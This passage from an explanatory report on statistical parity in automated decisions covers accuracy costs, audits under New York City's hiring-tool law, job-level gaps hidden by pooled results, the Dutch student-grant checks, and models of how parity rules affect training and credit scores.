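Separate cut-offs reduced the gap to 0.01 in the Adult data and zero in the bank data. Accuracy fell by much less than the share of decisions that had to change, because many of those decisions were close to the cut-off. The 1.8 points of accuracy lost on the Adult data are still nearly a fifth of the model's advantage over refusing everyone. Without this comparison, a fall in accuracy can look trivial.

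Accuracy falls much more when group and label are strongly correlated. Zafar and colleagues created 4,000 artificial cases, half of them with positive labels, and trained a model that was 87% accurate. It selected 33% of one group and 74% of the other, and bringing these rates to 50% and 51% reduced accuracy to 74%. In a second version of the data, with a stronger correlation, the initial rates were 21% and 87%. Bringing them close to parity reduced accuracy to 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

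Experiments by Khatti and colleagues in 2025 suggest that newer methods still reduce accuracy. The researchers required a selection ratio of at least 0.8 and trained a neural network on the Adult data, where the ratio would otherwise have been between 0.3 and 0.4. The network was 81.4% accurate, compared with 84.6% when they instead limited a different fairness measure, which left the ratio well below 0.8. This difference is larger than the loss Zafar and colleagues measured for near-exact parity, so the choice of model and method may matter as much as the target. Most of the loss was in predictions for men, which were 76.4% accurate instead of 81.0%. Predictions for women were 91.5% accurate instead of 92.0%.

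Khatti and colleagues reached the required ratio with 90.1% accuracy on records of law students, where the ratio was already between 0.7 and 0.8. Accuracy was 89.9% when they applied only the other fairness measure. An organisation that is already close to the required ratio can therefore expect to lose very little accuracy by meeting it.

Adding requirements can reduce accuracy far more. When Khatti and colleagues imposed both fairness measures on the Adult data, accuracy fell to 75.7%. About three quarters of the people in those records have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have been about as accurate.

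## What happens once parity is checked or required

A system can meet a parity target on its developer's test data and miss it among real applicants. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from New York City's law on hiring tools. A lasting requirement may also change how employers, workers and borrowers behave. These changes are harder to observe, so much of the work on them relies on economic models.

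### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Local Law 144 covers tools that employers use to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. Employers must post on their websites the selection rates and impact ratios from the yearly audit described earlier, along with the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. They must also tell applicants that they use such a tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

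The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this description, so two firms with identical software can differ on whether the law applies to them.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had posted both. An outsider can't tell whether the others have no such tool, think the law does not apply to them or are withholding an audit, so the results do not show that they broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Most employers in the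 sample hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample may not be typical of the city.

The reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. This may be because most tools select groups at similar rates, but employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for failing to publish is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

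Results were less favourable in a larger collection of audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be reconciled with the earlier result because an audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and every combination of them can contain 23 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex, rather than sex alone.

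Missing data make the published ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Suppose another 100 people had applied to the lender without stating their group, and all of them belonged to group B. If the lender refused them all, group B's approval rate would be 90/400 = 22.5%. If it approved them all, the rate would be 190/400 = 47.5%. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's 40% could therefore be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.19.

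Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they instead assumed these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

The city has done little to check the reports. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. City officials had examined 32 published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department responsible.

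The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints. The department has since gained money and staff, and WilmerHale advises companies in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from it in general.

### Gaps that appear only job by job

The city's rules let auditors pool records from different jobs and from every employer that uses the same tool, a problem that better enforcement would not solve. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disparity this pooling can hide.

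The study used records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its own database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The records cover nearly 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

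Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. Every group's rate was at least 90% of the white rate, so the pooled results passed the four-fifths rule.

The researchers then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

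| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the white rate, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had equal rates | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The results also varied by occupation. The models had an adverse impact on black applicants in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions and 16 of 115 business and finance positions, but in only 2 of 64 sales positions.

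In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains the pattern by imagining a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose the model recommends 60% of black applicants and 40% of white applicants for the warehouse, with the rates reversed in finance. If each group sends half its applications to each job, both groups are recommended at an overall rate of 50%. Pooling the jobs hides a 20-point gap in each, whereas pooling the departments at Berkeley created a gap that mostly disappeared when each department was examined separately.

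Bommasani and colleagues compared pooled and separate ratios but did not examine the audits employers had published under the city's law. Their data come from one company, and about 60% of the applicants did not state their race. They also could not tell whether the recommended applicants would have been better employees, or whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps. But the US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, and the researchers sensibly recommend that auditors do the same. Because separate results are based on fewer people, an auditor should also report the number of applicants for each position.

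### The Dutch student-grant checks

Investigators have also used parity to examine a fraud-detection system. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm to help choose which students to check. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and the agency wanted to find those who claimed it while living at home. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' address, and did not use ethnic origin.

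Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, obtained figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. It found that students with a non-European migration background made up a larger share of those selected for checks than of the students who received the grant. In 2024 the education minister accepted that the checks had been indirectly discriminatory and apologised.

Shares are enough to calculate the ratio of the two groups' selection rates. If a group makes up a share a of the pool and a share s of the people selected, its rate divided by everyone else's is

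s(1 − a) / [a(1 − s)].

Suppose a group made up 20% of grant recipients and 50% of those selected for a check. The ratio would be (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.5) = 4, so its members would be four times as likely as other students to be checked. Dividing 50% by 20% gives 2.5, because that compares the group with all recipients, including its own members.

The comparison does not show whether members of the group misused the grant more often. The agency's records of past fraud don't show this either, because it could find fraud only among the students it checked. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining whether base rates differ before relying on statistical parity. The agency could get a fairer estimate of these rates by checking a random sample of students. Even if the rates differed, it would still have to show that its risk factors predicted misuse well enough to justify the extra checks on honest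 students.

### Passing a test without changing the system

Raghavan and Kim point out that a firm worried about failing a parity test could add well-qualified members of the protected group to its test data. This would raise the group's measured rate without changing how the model treats real applicants. If the lender added nine applicants from group B whom its model approves, the group's approval rate would be 99/309 = 32%, just enough to pass the four-fifths rule. With 50 such applicants, the rate would be 140/350 = 40%, the same as group A's.

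Some New York auditors used data that could reveal almost nothing about the tool being audited. The city allows artificial test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected were based on such data. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores do not depend on race or sex, so the selection rates will be similar whatever tool the employer uses. In another audit's test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

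Small samples also help a firm that wants to pass. If the lender tested its model on 60 randomly chosen applicants from group A and 30 from group B, it would pass the four-fifths rule about 40% of the time, even though its true ratio is 0.75. It could also draw several samples and publish the best result. The lender would pass far more often if only a statistically significant gap counted as a failure.

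Choosing convenient data can have the same effect. Under the New York rules, an employer may publish an audit that contains little or no data from its own applicants, because the auditor can pool other employers' records. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an audit can also leave out certain periods, as long as the employer discloses this. The employer may have a good reason, such as a change in the software, but it could also leave out a year because the results were bad.

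Firms can also make such mistakes in good faith. Pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from every model before using it, yet Bommasani and colleagues still found large gaps in some positions. A developer has to guess who will apply, and a sample with the right proportions of men and women may still differ from real applicants in education or experience. An employer should therefore repeat the test on actual applicants after it starts using a tool.

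### Checks that use labels

Raghavan and Kim would keep parity tests but add three checks before an organisation uses a model. These checks need labels, which are easier to obtain before the model is in use because the developer has records with known outcomes. Once it is in use, an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

- **Predictive validity** is how well the model predicts the outcome overall. For yes-or-no decisions, a firm would report the true positive rate and the share of approved people who have the positive label. It should calculate both at the cut-off it plans to use.
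- **Differential validity** is the difference in predictive accuracy between groups.
- **Subgroup calibration** is whether people with the same score are equally likely to have the positive label in every group.

These checks would expose the lender described earlier, which chose carefully in group A and drew names at random in group B. The lender could discover the difference in repayment from past records before it made any loans.

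Biased labels can make all three checks misleading, so Raghavan and Kim want firms to document where their labels come from. They also suggest training a separate model for each group and looking for large differences between the models, which may mean that similar people received different labels.

Raghavan and Kim argue that, even with these checks, passing an audit should not protect a firm from later legal claims, because immunity would give the firm a stronger reason to manipulate the data. New York's law does not offer such protection.

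### Equal hiring rates and the incentive to train

A parity requirement may change the applicants themselves as well as the decisions about them. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury studied this possibility in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, workers decide whether to train for a skilled job. Employers can't see who has trained, so they rely on an imperfect test and on their beliefs about each group. If they think few members of a group have trained, they require higher test scores from its members. Those workers then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, and the employers' belief comes true even if the groups are equally able.

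In a simple version with invented numbers, half of trained workers pass the test and the other half get an unclear result. Of untrained workers, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. The job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly from zero to $10,000 in both groups. The employer loses three times as much on a bad hire as it gains on a good one, so hiring people with unclear results is profitable only if more than about 55% of their group has trained.

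Suppose the employer trusts group A and hires its members with unclear results. Trained members are certain to get the job, and untrained members have a 20% chance. Training is therefore worth 80% of $10,000, or $8,000, and 80% of the group trains. The employer distrusts group B and hires only those who pass. Training raises their chance from zero to 50%, so it is worth $5,000 and half the group trains. Both of the employer's beliefs prove correct, and it hires 84% of group A and 25% of group B.

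If the law requires equal rates, the cheapest way to comply is to hire 84% of group B too, because the group makes up only a tenth of applicants. Hiring everyone with an unclear result raises the group's rate to 60%. To reach 84%, the employer must also hire 60% of those who failed. An untrained member of group B now has a 68% chance of getting the job, so training is worth only $3,200 and the share who train falls to 32%. The employer must then hire even more people who failed, which further weakens the incentive to train. If the employer updates its belief after each round, the share who train settles at 20%, so the stereotype is more accurate than before even though the hiring rates are equal.

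Parity can also remove the stereotype. Suppose training costs up to $20,000 and a bad hire costs only as much as a good hire earns. At first, 40% of group A and 25% of group B train, and the employer hires 52% of group A and 12.5% of group B. To equalise the rates, it needs to hire only a fifth of the group B members who failed. Training becomes more valuable to group B than before the law, and the share who train rises to 40%, at which point the employer would treat the groups alike even without the law.

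| | First case, exact parity | First case, four-fifths rule | Second case, exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: share who train | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Group B: before the rule | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Group B: next round | 32% | 66% | 32% |
| Group B: eventually | 20% | 80% | 40% |

The middle column shows that a weaker rule can succeed where exact parity fails. Under the four-fifths rule, the employer has to hire only 67% of group B. It can reach that rate by accepting applicants with unclear results and about 18% of those who failed, so training is still worthwhile. Other numbers could give a different outcome, but the example supports raising a target gradually when the initial gap is large.

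The model assumes that the employer can't improve its test, train workers itself or recruit better applicants. Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) suggests that real employers do adapt. Miller studied US workplaces that came under affirmative action rules when their firms won federal contracts. The black share of employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points over five years, and kept rising at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying. Miller attributes this partly to better methods of screening applicants.

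Miller's result is more consistent with the model's good outcome than with its bad one, in which hiring from group B would fall as soon as the law was lifted. However, the federal rules did not require equal selection rates, and the study did not measure whether more workers trained.

### Equal approval rates and later credit scores

In lending, the danger is that additional loans will harm the people who receive them. Lydia Liu and colleagues modelled this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, while the scores of refused applicants stay the same. In experiments based on US credit scores, the researchers assumed a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150. If p is the chance of repayment, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if

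75p > 150(1 − p),

which means that p must be above two thirds.

The table applies these figures to the lender's 300 applicants in group B, with the 20 extra approvals that parity requires if the total stays at 330. The second row uses the link between scores and repayment assumed in the previous section. The numbers of people who repay and default are rounded.

| Approvals in group B | Repay | Default | Average change in the group's credit scores |
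|---|---|---|---|
| Present model: 90 | 70 | 20 | +7.5 |
| Parity: the next 20 in the ranking | 79 | 31 | +4.3 |
| Parity: 20 refused applicants chosen at random | 73 | 37 | −0.4 |
| Parity: the next 20 each have an 80% chance of repaying | 86 | 24 | +9.5 |

With careful selection, group B's average score still rises under parity, but by less than it would without parity. It falls if the lender chooses the extra borrowers at random. Even with careful selection, it would fall if parity required about 40 more loans instead of 20, because the lender would have to go further down its ranking. In the last row, a cautious lender had been refusing people who were likely to repay, and parity helps the group.

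Liu and colleagues prove that a lender that only maximises profit will not lower a group's average score if the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from a repaid loan is larger for the lender than for the borrower. Such a lender stops lending before the loans begin to harm borrowers on average. Requiring parity or equal true positive rates can push the lender past that point. Both criteria are easier to justify if the lender's scores underestimate the protected group's likelihood of repaying, because more of the additional borrowers will then repay.

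The model covers only one round of lending and measures the result by credit scores alone. A loan that pays for a qualification or a reliable car may benefit someone even if their score later falls. The model also assumes that people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group.

Later work has examined some of these assumptions. D'Amour and colleagues simulated many rounds of lending in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020) and found that analyzing a single round can miss important long-term effects. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson studied US credit data in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) and found that credit scores predict default less accurately for historically disadvantaged groups, largely because their credit files contain less information. More of the applicants refused in these groups may therefore be good borrowers, but lenders can't identify them from the scores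 alone. Neither study followed a real lender that had adopted parity. Such a lender could provide evidence by tracking the additional borrowers' repayments and credit scores.
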